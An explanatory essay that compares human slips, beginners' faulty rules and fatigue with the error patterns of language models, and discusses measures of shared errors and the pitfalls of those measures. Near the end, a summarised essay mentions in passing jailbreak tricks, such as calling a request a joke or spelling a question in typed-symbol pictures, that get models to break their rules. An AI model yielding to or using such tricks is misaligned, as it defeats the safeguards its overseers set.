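# Do the errors of AI models resemble those of human beginners and tired people?

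## How people err through slips, inexperience and fatigue

People use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to write software, summarise records and carry out long office tasks. When the output is wrong, they tend to say the model was careless, worked like a junior employee, or got tired towards the end. This comparison with people matters because it affects how they check the output. A reviewer who pictures a careless expert will trust the hard reasoning and look for typos, while one who pictures a tired colleague will read the last pages most closely. If the errors are elsewhere, that effort is wasted. Testing the comparison requires a fairly exact account of how people err, and psychologists have had parts of one for decades.

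A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking the token is called sampling. Because of the randomness, the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly another time. The text the model can read at each step is its context. It includes the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own earlier output, so an early error becomes part of the input for everything the model writes later. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and editing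 the program.

### Slips

In the widest sense, an error is any wrong output or action. A slip is an error in which someone with the right intention takes the wrong action. The classic account is the psychologist Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), for which he examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection.

Norman explained slips through a theory of how skilled people act. He used "schema" to mean an organised piece of knowledge that can direct an action. An intention such as driving home is a high-level "parent" schema, and forming it activates many "child" schemas for parts of the job, such as holding the speed, braking and turning at the right corner. Each child schema has a level of activation and a set of trigger conditions. It takes control when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. The match need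 not be exact, and a very active schema can take control on a poorer match. A practised driver therefore only has to decide to go home and can then talk to a passenger, because the child schemas need little supervision except at a few critical points.

Suppose the driver wants to stop at the fish store, which is just off the usual route home. This requires a new schema, which must be triggered at the junction where the routes part. If it isn't active enough at that moment, the much stronger home schema continues, and the driver gets home without any fish, as in Norman's example.

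This is a capture error, a slip in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended action. Another person in Norman's collection, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to Jack, Queen, King. The British psychologist James Reason, whom Norman quotes, thought a routine was more likely to take over if the person had used it often and recently, and most likely when something else occupied the mind. Capture errors are predictable because they happen where two sequences share some steps and then diverge, and the wrong action is nearly always the more common one.

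Norman sorted other slips by the stage at which the action goes wrong. A person may specify the intention too loosely and put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Or the person may misread the situation, pick up a ringing office phone and shout "Come in" at it. The activation of an intention can fade, which leaves someone staring into the refrigerator and wondering why. An action can also be triggered wrongly, as when a runner who was counting steps answered a stranger's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". Norman conceded that many of his examples would fit under more than one heading and that most slips have several causes. This limits what anyone can infer from how a single error looks, whether a person or a machine made it.

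Surroundings matter as much as the mechanism in absent-minded slips. In diary studies from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, which Reason recalled in *From little slips to big disasters* (2017), these slips occurred mostly in highly familiar, little-changing places such as kitchens, bathrooms and offices. Errors from ignorance would be expected in roughly the opposite settings, where a person has not yet automated a routine that could take over.

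People catch many of their own slips, some in mid-action. Norman took this as evidence for a monitoring mechanism separate from whatever selects and executes the act. The monitor has to compare what happened with what the person expected, and it can register a slip only if the two differ. People notice some discrepancies late. One woman poured orange juice into her coffee cup, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. Omissions are harder to detect, because if the person forgets both the action and the intention, hardly anything is left to signal the error. A collection of slips contains only those that somebody noticed, so it probably overstates how often people catch their slips.

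### Skills, rules and knowledge

Norman deliberately set aside cases where the intention itself was wrong. The best starting point for those is a classification of work rather than of errors, which Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had earlier designed the control room of a Danish reactor and studied how technicians found faults in electronic circuits. He wanted to know what operators do with the information in front of them.

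Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious control, and people usually cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored rule, like a recipe, which they can generally state. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits. The person has to formulate the goal explicitly, devise a plan, and test it either by trial and error or in thought, using a mental model of how the thing works. The boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour depends on the person's training and attention.

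Moving up to knowledge-based reasoning is hard, even for well-trained people. Rasmussen illustrated this with the testimony of operators from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. They had interpreted their gauges using an emergency procedure written for other accidents. No procedure covered what was happening, and one operator told Congress that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

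Reason based his own division of errors on these levels. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course uses his 1990 definitions, in which slips and lapses are failures to carry out or store a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. A mistake is a failure of the plan, in which the person does exactly what they intended but the intended action is wrong.

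Driving past the fish store where you meant to stop is a slip, caused by a strong habit and a distracted mind. Forgetting to put water in the coffee maker is a lapse, a failure of memory or attention often caused by an interruption. Braking hard on ice is a rule-based mistake, in which the driver applies a rule that works on a dry road because the situation seems similar. A visitor who walks to the middle of town because he assumes the railway station must be there makes a knowledge-based mistake. Such mistakes arise when the situation is new and the person's knowledge is patchy, and lecture slides by Chris Johnson at the University of Glasgow add workload as another condition.

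The same pattern appears in hospitals, where the stakes are higher. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital* draws on nurses' own accounts. One experienced nurse described giving a patient co-codamol, a compound painkiller, when the prescription was for codeine. She was busy, and the patient had been on co-codamol since admission and had only just changed. A newly qualified nurse had misunderstood how to space "when required" doses over 24 hours, and would have kept making that error until somebody corrected her. Of the errors that the researchers could classify, sixteen were slips or lapses and only five were mistakes. That ratio is weak evidence, since nurses can report only the errors they recognised, and mistakes are harder to recognise.

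Junior doctors show a similar split by type of task. In *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, their errors in choosing treatments and setting priorities were commonly rule-based mistakes. For example, some decided to order an electrocardiogram before checking that the patient's airway was clear. In manual procedures the typical error was a slip or lapse, such as leaving the tourniquet on the arm after inserting a cannula. So beginners make slips as well as mistakes, in the parts of the job that have already become routine.

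Safety researchers commonly assume that skilled workers tend to make slips and lapses, while unskilled workers tend to make mistakes. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of South Korean accidents, treats this as well known, but its accident reports did not record how skilled the workers were, so it couldn't test the claim. Better evidence comes from classrooms.

### Beginners' faulty rules

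In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found that many of beginners' errors are systematic rather than random. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978) describes a computer system that tried to explain why a pupil gets a sum wrong. A "bug" in their sense is a specific faulty version of the correct procedure, which the pupil follows faithfully.

The best-known bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top. Given 42 − 18, a pupil with this bug subtracts 2 from 8 in the ones column and 1 from 4 in the tens column, and answers 36 instead of 24. Anyone who suspects the pupil is following this rule can predict the pupil's next answers.

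| Problem | Correct answer | Answer under the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 |
| 42 − 18 | 24 | 36 |
| 81 − 37 | 44 | 56 |
| 503 − 168 | 335 | 465 |

The rule predicts that pupils will err on exactly those problems in which a lower digit exceeds the one above it, and it predicts every digit of their wrong answers. If a pupil's errors were random two-digit numbers, the chance of matching 36 would be about one in ninety, and the chance of matching both 36 and 56 about one in eight thousand. Real errors cluster near the right answer, so chance matches are more likely than these odds suggest, but repeated matches are still unlikely. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, credited a pupil with a bug only if the bug generated the answers to an entire test. By contrast, a pupil who knows how to borrow but slips by miscounting once might write 25 for 42 − 18, then get the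 next ten problems right.

Brown and Kurt VanLehn had a catalogue of such rules, or bugs, from several thousand pupils' tests, and they proposed that a bug is usually a patch. A pupil who never learned some piece of the procedure, or has forgotten it, reaches a step that seems impossible. Instead of stopping there, as a computer program would, the pupil improvises and goes on.

A pupil who has learned to borrow, but not what to do when the next digit is zero, will have trouble with 305 − 107. In the units column 5 is less than 7, so the pupil has to borrow from the tens, but can't take 1 from the 0 there. One repair is to add 10 to the units without changing the tens. The units become 15 − 7 = 8, the tens 0 − 0 = 0 and the hundreds 3 − 1 = 2, which gives 208 instead of 198. Another repair is to borrow straight from the hundreds, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 there and gives 108. Because the same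 gap in knowledge can lead to either bug, a pupil might switch between them from one test to the next without understanding any more than before, so the stability of such errors is a matter of degree.

Teaching can lead pupils to learn a faulty rule. Brown and VanLehn cite Richard Young and Tim O'Shea, who modelled pupils who borrow in every column, even when they don't need to. A child might pick this up from a run of exercises in which borrowing was always necessary. *Production system model of skill-correction*, a set of lecture notes on Young and O'Shea's work, advises teachers that learners have to practise telling when a rule applies, and that more repetition of the rule on its own may make things worse.

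Consistent faulty rules explain a large share of beginners' errors, but not all of them. Orey and Burton (1992) noted in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs designed to diagnose such rules had failed to diagnose roughly half of the children they analysed. Some of the undiagnosed children's errors will be slips, and others may follow rules that nobody had thought to look for.

Misconception is the broader term for a stable false belief or faulty rule that repeatedly produces the same wrong answers. For example, many novice programmers read the line `y = x + 1` as an equation that stays true. In most programming languages, it makes the computer calculate x + 1 once and store the result in y. Suppose a program sets x to 3, runs `y = x + 1`, and then sets x to 10. A novice with this misconception expects y to be 11, but it is still 4. They will make the same mistake in every program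 that changes x after such a line.

It is harder to infer a programmer's misconception from a finished program than to infer a bug in someone's subtraction method from their test answers. A loop that runs one time too many may come from a false belief about when the computer checks the stopping condition, or the programmer may have miscounted. Telling these apart requires knowing what the programmer was trying to do.

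### Fatigue

The scientific study of tired attention began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He reproduced the monotony of the job in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how observers watched a hand move round a blank clock face in regular steps and had to report the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more gently after that. Psychologists call this decline in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. The pattern describes groups, and individuals often don't follow it, so it is a poor guide to when a given person will start to miss signals.

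According to Klein and Feltmate's historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

When an observer's detection rate falls, the observer may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. Researchers have studied this distinction since the early 1960s. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by using false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later, hits are down to 60%. If false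 alarms have dropped to about 1.3%, d′ is still about 2.5 and the observer has only become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 1.9 and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

The largest attempt to settle the matter from laboratory studies was a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, which covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, published between 1980 and 1992. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with a mean effect size of 0.71. This is the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by a measure of the variability in that difference, and it is sizeable by the usual conventions. Earlier reviewers had mostly found that observers became more cautious, and that sensitivity declined only in special circumstances.

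That result has since been challenged, with good reason. Observers in modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms, so their false alarms can hardly fall further. When these observers grow more cautious, their hits drop but their false alarms barely change, and the formula counts that pattern as lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they added lures, such as creatures without four legs, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only targets and lures, the shift towards caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that they had ignored much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Still, the newest analyses tend to support Thomson and colleagues. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes a shift towards fitting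 whole response curves, and one such study from 2026 found changes in caution, guessing and the rate of lapses, but not in sensitivity. Tired observers may therefore detect targets as well as ever when they are paying attention, but pay attention less of the time.

Psychologists also disagree about the cause of the decline. According to overload theories, watching for rare signals is demanding work that uses up a limited mental resource. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting studies in which heavier demands or sleep loss made the decline steeper. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts. People do report more off-task thinking as a session goes on, and some have done worse on an easy watch alone than when they were also given a second task. Both heavy and light demands can thus produce a decline, which is hard for either theory to explain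 alone. One study found a pronounced decline at low and high load but none in between, though later work has not always reproduced this pattern.

In motivational theories, the resource stays constant. In the opportunity-cost version, people weigh the value of continuing against that of doing something else, mostly without awareness, and continuing seems less worthwhile as time passes. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call fits this fairly well, since a call should not restore a depleted resource. His failure to improve performance by urging people on fits it less well. Rewards during a watch have helped, but only briefly in one study. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite newer experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, and they conclude that no single theory accounts for all the data.

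Most work, including that of office workers, programmers and language models, requires producing something at nearly every step rather than watching for rare signals. A working-memory experiment resembles this kind of work more closely. *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports on 36 male students who did a "2-back" task for 100 minutes. Digits appeared one at a time, and participants pressed one key if the digit matched the one two places earlier and another if it did not. The researchers compared the first ten minutes with the last ten, using the 80 minutes in between to tire people out. In the 29 participants whose data they kept, errors rose from about 12.7% to 18.4% of responses. Omissions rose only from 0.8% to 1.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also became faster. Their correct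 responses took 626 milliseconds on average at the start and 537 at the end.

The tired participants answered as often as before, but faster and with a higher proportion of errors. Brain recordings suggested weaker attention and memory updating late in the session, which is consistent with impairment. But because participants sped up, there may be a simpler explanation, that they wanted to finish and traded accuracy for speed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It had no rested group doing the same final ten minutes, and it included only people who had made more than 20 errors.

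The general size of such effects is unsettled. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects With a Pragmatic Framework*, compared three meta-analyses of performance after earlier mental effort. One found an average effect size of 0.62, another found 0.17, and the third found averages from 0.24 to 0.79 depending on the task. They also cite two field studies of hospital meetings that plan cancer treatment, in which cases early on the agenda got better decisions.

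People are also unreliable judges of their own fatigue. Soukup and colleagues note that they may be mentally tired without being aware of it. In a simulated six-hour flight, hourly breaks made the crew feel more alert but did not improve their measured vigilance. Participants in the working-memory study did report much more fatigue by the end, so the feeling is somewhat informative, but people can't use it to tell which of their answers are wrong.

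Fatigue may also affect the monitor that Norman inferred from slips. In quick-response tasks, people usually take longer on the trial after an error than on the trial after a correct response. The obvious interpretation is that they noticed the error and are waiting for more evidence before committing again. Some psychologists think instead that the error surprises and briefly distracts them. This slowing can weaken or vanish during long sessions, which suggests that tired people register their errors less, or care less about them. The reaction times that Xiao and colleagues published are for the erroneous responses themselves, so they do not measure this slowing.

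### Signatures of the three types

The categories overlap, because fatigue is a state of the person while a slip is a form of error. A tired expert makes slips, and a tired beginner can make both slips and mistakes. Each type still leaves its own traces, some of which can be measured in anything that produces answers. The hardest trace to assess, even in people, is whether they notice the error. JoHo's *Summaries per chapter with the 1st edition of A Life in Error*, a study guide to one of Reason's books, reports his view that mistakes are more complex than slips and harder to spot. A pupil who writes 36 under 42 − 18, for example, has no reason to feel that anything went wrong.

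| | Slips and lapses | Beginners' mistakes | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | In familiar, practised work, above all where a habit and the intended action part ways; after interruptions | On every problem that calls on the faulty or missing rule, early or late in the day | Later in a session, though on a watch for rare signals much of the drop comes in the first half hour |
| What form they take | An action that would suit a similar situation, or a step that the person skips or repeats | The same wrong answer each time, predictable from the rule | Missed signals on a watch; in a fast memory task, more wrong answers at higher speed |
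| How they change over time | Scattered; the person usually gets the same step right next time | Stable until the person learns better or patches the gap differently | They grow with time on task and ease after a break |
| What relieves them | Attention at the critical point; objects and controls that don't look alike | Teaching that corrects the rule and shows when it applies; rest does nothing | Breaks, interruptions, feedback, interest in the task; urging did not help Mackworth's observers |
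| Whether the person notices | Often, sometimes in mid-action; less often with omissions | Seldom without outside feedback, because the answer agrees with the belief | In part; people feel tired but misjudge how well they are doing |

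## What counts as resemblance, and what theory predicts

Errors can resemble each other in five ways: how often they occur, which items they occur on, what form they take, how they change over time, and what causes them. A model's errors may resemble a given type of human error in some of these ways but not others. Someone who calls a model careless has usually noticed one resemblance, often in form, and assumed the rest.

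Subtraction shows that errors can easily match in one of the five ways and differ in another. Two pupils can each get a quarter of their sums wrong without missing any of the same ones. Two others can both fail on 42 − 18, one writing 36 because of the smaller-from-larger rule, the other 25 because of a miscount. A tired pupil who knows how to borrow might also write 36, but she will get it right in the morning, while the pupil with the faulty rule will write 36 again. Even errors that follow the same time course can have different causes. They may pile up towards the end of a long report because the writer was tired or because the last chapters were the hardest.

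### Measuring shared errors

An error rate measures only the first respect, how often errors occur. To find out whether two answerers fail on the same items, researchers have to compare them item by item. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) does this for people and image-recognition networks, using Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters. The resulting measure, called error consistency, is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, and it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

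Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions. The person gets 20 wrong, and the model gets 10 wrong, including 5 that the person also got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions, the 75 that both got right and the 5 that both got wrong. That sounds like a lot, but if their errors were unrelated, they would still both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, which makes 74%. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

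κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two lists of right and wrong answers. It compares the share of joint errors with the 2% that chance predicts:

φ = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25

The raw table is more useful than either number to someone checking the model's work. Half of the model's errors are on questions the person also got wrong, whereas only a fifth would be if the errors were unrelated. A reviewer who checked only the model's answers to the 20 questions this person got wrong would catch 5 of its 10 errors.

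Whether 0.23 is high depends on how well people agree with each other. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa between two people was 0.33. Between a person and a standard network it was 0.07, barely above chance, while two networks of quite different design reached 0.71. Those networks are now outdated. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, the kappas between people and newer vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, though on different pictures.

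Geirhos and colleagues argue that two systems can share a strategy only if they err on the same inputs. This works for systematic errors such as misconceptions, but less well for slips. Two careless people who do a sum in exactly the same way will often slip in different places, so a low kappa is weak evidence that two systems aren't careless in similar ways. Geirhos and colleagues also argue, correctly, that shared errors don't prove a shared strategy, since two programs can sort a list identically by different methods.

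The third measure, difficulty agreement, compares how hard each item is for people and for models, rather than which individuals failed it. Researchers rank the items by the proportion of people who get them wrong, rank them again by the proportion of models (or of repeated runs of one model) that do, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because only the order matters, a model that errs a tenth as often as people can still score 1.

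*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 21 models and four sets of exam questions with difficulty data from real students. It treated the models as a class of pupils and fitted a standard test-theory formula, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. The correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.13 for medical licensing questions and between 0.30 and 0.39 for reading, writing and mathematics. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) found similar correlations, 0.28 to 0.42, for words in a newspaper spelling puzzle. *HUME* (2025) found a higher correlation, 0.52, but it compared average scores on 19 whole tasks, and people and models can find the same tasks hard without failing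 on the same items within them.

### Three confounds

Kappa and phi both depend on the two error rates. Even if all ten of the model's errors in the example were among the person's twenty, kappa would be only 0.62 and phi 0.67. If the model erred on one question in a hundred, the highest possible values would drop to about 0.08 and 0.20. A model that keeps improving will therefore look less human on kappa, even if people also make every error it still makes.

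Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that kappa is easy to interpret only when the two accuracies are close, and earlier comparisons of people with vision models included cases where the accuracies were far apart. When they recalculated the published results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained clear, but many differences between vision models did not. In their simulations, a 95% interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, so a kappa of 0.23 from 100 questions would be a very rough estimate.

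Rank correlation avoids the problem of unequal error rates only if both sides still make errors. At least 90% of the models in Li and colleagues' study solved three quarters of the medical questions, which leaves little variation to rank. The low correlation mostly reflects the number of questions that are hard for students and trivial for models, and is much less informative about which questions the models still get wrong.

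Answer formats create a different problem by limiting which errors are possible. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Multiple choice allows a little more variety, but test writers usually choose the wrong options to tempt students, so a model's wrong answer will usually be one that somebody expected from a student. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Embers of Autoregression* that a test designed for people may bring out only the errors people are prone to and miss those peculiar to models.

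Kappa ignores the form of errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that it counts two different wrong answers to the same question as agreement. They devised a stricter measure that uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, and other researchers score how closely a model's choice of distractors follows that of students. Form can matter a good deal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on a question from a public collection of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas two answerers picking at random among three distractors would match a third of the time.

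Pooling is the confound that readers most easily overlook. Many studies compare one model with the combined answers of hundreds or thousands of people, and combining answers changes the pattern of errors. If five people each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of one another, their majority answer is wrong on only about 6%. Pooling removes most of their individual slips but keeps any misconception that most of the five share. A model that makes scattered errors, as each of the five does, could therefore look unlike people when compared with the pooled answers. Geirhos and colleagues similarly object that pooling participants discards the pattern of individual trials.

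The measure of a model's performance can be too coarse as well. A single right-or-wrong answer doesn't show whether the model nearly missed the question. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the best model's right-or-wrong answers on an exam for physician assistants had a correlation of 0.27 with how difficult people found the questions. For the probability a model assigned to the correct option, the correlation was as high as 0.39. Part of the apparent difference between people and models thus comes from how researchers record the answers. A fair baseline would be how well one person's answers correlate with the same measure of human difficulty.

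### The case for likeness

The most obvious reason to expect human-like errors is that models learn from human writing. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of human text, which includes people's errors. When many writers share a false belief, a continuation that repeats it may be the most probable one, and the model will tend to produce it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these errors "imitative falsehoods".

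However, that text comes from many people, and a model trained on many people's text can be more accurate than any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on the experts' statements. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. On a typical fact, about twenty experts gave the correct answer and the other eighty gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was the most common. The effect depended on always taking the model's most probable token. With ordinary random sampling, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already shown something similar for chess in *Transcendence*,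 where a model trained on game records could sometimes outplay every player in the data.

The argument from human text predicts that slips and confusions peculiar to one person will mostly cancel out, while misconceptions that many people share will survive. Even shared misconceptions can disappear if the people who know better write more about the subject, which Abreu and colleagues also simulated. Many slips never reach the text at all, because writers correct them before anyone else reads it. If this argument is right, a model should resemble a beginner with popular false beliefs more than a careless or tired expert.

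*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a proof that human errors are not the only source of a model's errors, because pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. According to the proof, the expected rate of false answers about such facts is at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. People also forget facts they met only once, but they often know that they have forgotten.

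The other argument for resemblance starts from limited resources. A person with too much to do takes shortcuts, and a model with too little capacity for a task might take the same ones. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". People under mental load tend to read such a sentence as its sensible counterpart, "The bartender blended the cocktail". The researchers asked comprehension questions about the sentences with no sums between the words, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve.

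The sums lowered people's accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. The gap in accuracy was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. But only 14 of the 33 participants passed the screening, and the researchers considered the sample too small for a statistical test. Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar shift on most sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accurate throughout. The other four did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the extra text itself seems to have lowered their accuracy, and the second task added little. The experiment supports a resemblance in the form of the errors for some models, but it does not establish the cause.

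Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when a prompt contains many. This resembles a person with too much on their mind, but here too the cause may be different. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used the phi coefficient to measure whether breaking one instruction was correlated with breaking another. The average was only 0.07, and the higher values came from pairs of instructions that govern the same feature of the output. The paper attributes these joint failures to that overlap and rejects human-like interference as the explanation.

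### The case for difference

McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training task in the opposite direction. They argued that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on tasks such as decoding a shift cipher, which means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, apparently because 30 appears more often in text.

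The wrong answers were also unusual in form. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". A careless person would more likely leave a few wrong letters in an otherwise correct sentence.

This still resembles a capture error in one way, because the more common output replaces the intended one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would show some of the same effect. For example, someone who decodes a sentence about "a bridge of their owl" may well write "own". The researchers expect people to be better than models at ignoring probability when a task has a fixed procedure, but they did not test any people, so this difference is a prediction.

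Training for reasoning weakened the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more reasoning tokens for improbable answers. On most tasks, it did about equally well on common and rare versions. For example, it sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until the researchers made the lists harder. Tuck and Verma report a possible sign of the effect in later models. Between 83% and 91% of human solvers found the words "data", "loll" and "acai" in the spelling puzzle, but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them, which Tuck and Verma attribute to the words' unusual letter patterns.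 The human figures may be inflated, since solvers could use hints.

Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens before the model processes it, gives models another source of error that people lack. A common word may be a single token, so the model must learn its spelling separately. Unusual spelling or capitals split the same word into different tokens. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, and 17% when they were written as words in alternating capitals. McCoy and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to wording, but tokenisation probably contributes. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark pupils' short answers, lists tokenisation and children's spelling among the causes of failure. It found that the answers human markers disagreed about were not necessarily the ones that models marked badly.

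Models also lack bodies. In one of McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to replace each letter in a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard, which anyone with a keyboard can do by looking at it. GPT-4 got no sentence entirely right. The share it got right rose to 1% when the prompt included the keyboard layout and to 12% when it listed the replacement for every letter, so missing information explains only part of the failure.

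A model has no body to tire, and nothing else in it wears out. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. It runs the same computation at its ten-thousandth token as at its first, with more text in the context. An hour's pause leaves the context unchanged, so theory predicts that rest will not help a model, but that clearing or shortening its context might. Performance could still fall over a long task in a way that looks like fatigue, either because of the accumulated text or simply because more steps bring more chances to fail. The effect of more steps can be calculated with formulas for the probability of completing them all without failure.

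### Schneier and Sanders's argument

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders observe in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that institutions catch human errors because they know roughly where to expect them. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospitals count surgical instruments. People err at the edges of their knowledge, in clusters, and more when they are tired or distracted. They also show signs of ignorance, so a person who makes errors in calculus is likely to answer "I don't know" to other calculus questions.

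They argue that a language model's errors are spread fairly evenly over all topics, and that the model states falsehoods as confidently as truths. It might be as likely to fail on a calculus question as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Checks designed for people would then miss many of the model's errors, so users would need new checks. One check they suggest is to ask the same question repeatedly in different words and combine the answers, which a person would not tolerate.

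They concede that models have several human-like traits. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they can alter people's answers in opinion polls. Models favour familiar names, which may resemble the way people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed symbols, would not.

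The essay contains no measurements, but both of its main claims can be tested. Errors cluster by topic if a model that fails one calculus question is more likely to fail another. Asking the model the same questions many times helps to show whether its errors are random. A model with a 10% error rate might have a 10% chance of failing any given question, or it might always fail the same tenth of the questions. Only the first case fits the essay's description.

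The strong form of the claim that AI errors don't cluster is hard to defend. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one language test. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be far below one. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a common cause, because some items are harder than others and some labels may be debatable. Absurd failures aren't spread evenly over exams either. Li and colleagues' models mostly failed between 0% and 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest, depending on the exam.

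The evidence better supports the weaker claim that models' errors cluster, but often around rare facts, improbable outputs and odd spellings, which people don't think of as topics. Such errors will seem random to a user watching for trouble with calculus.

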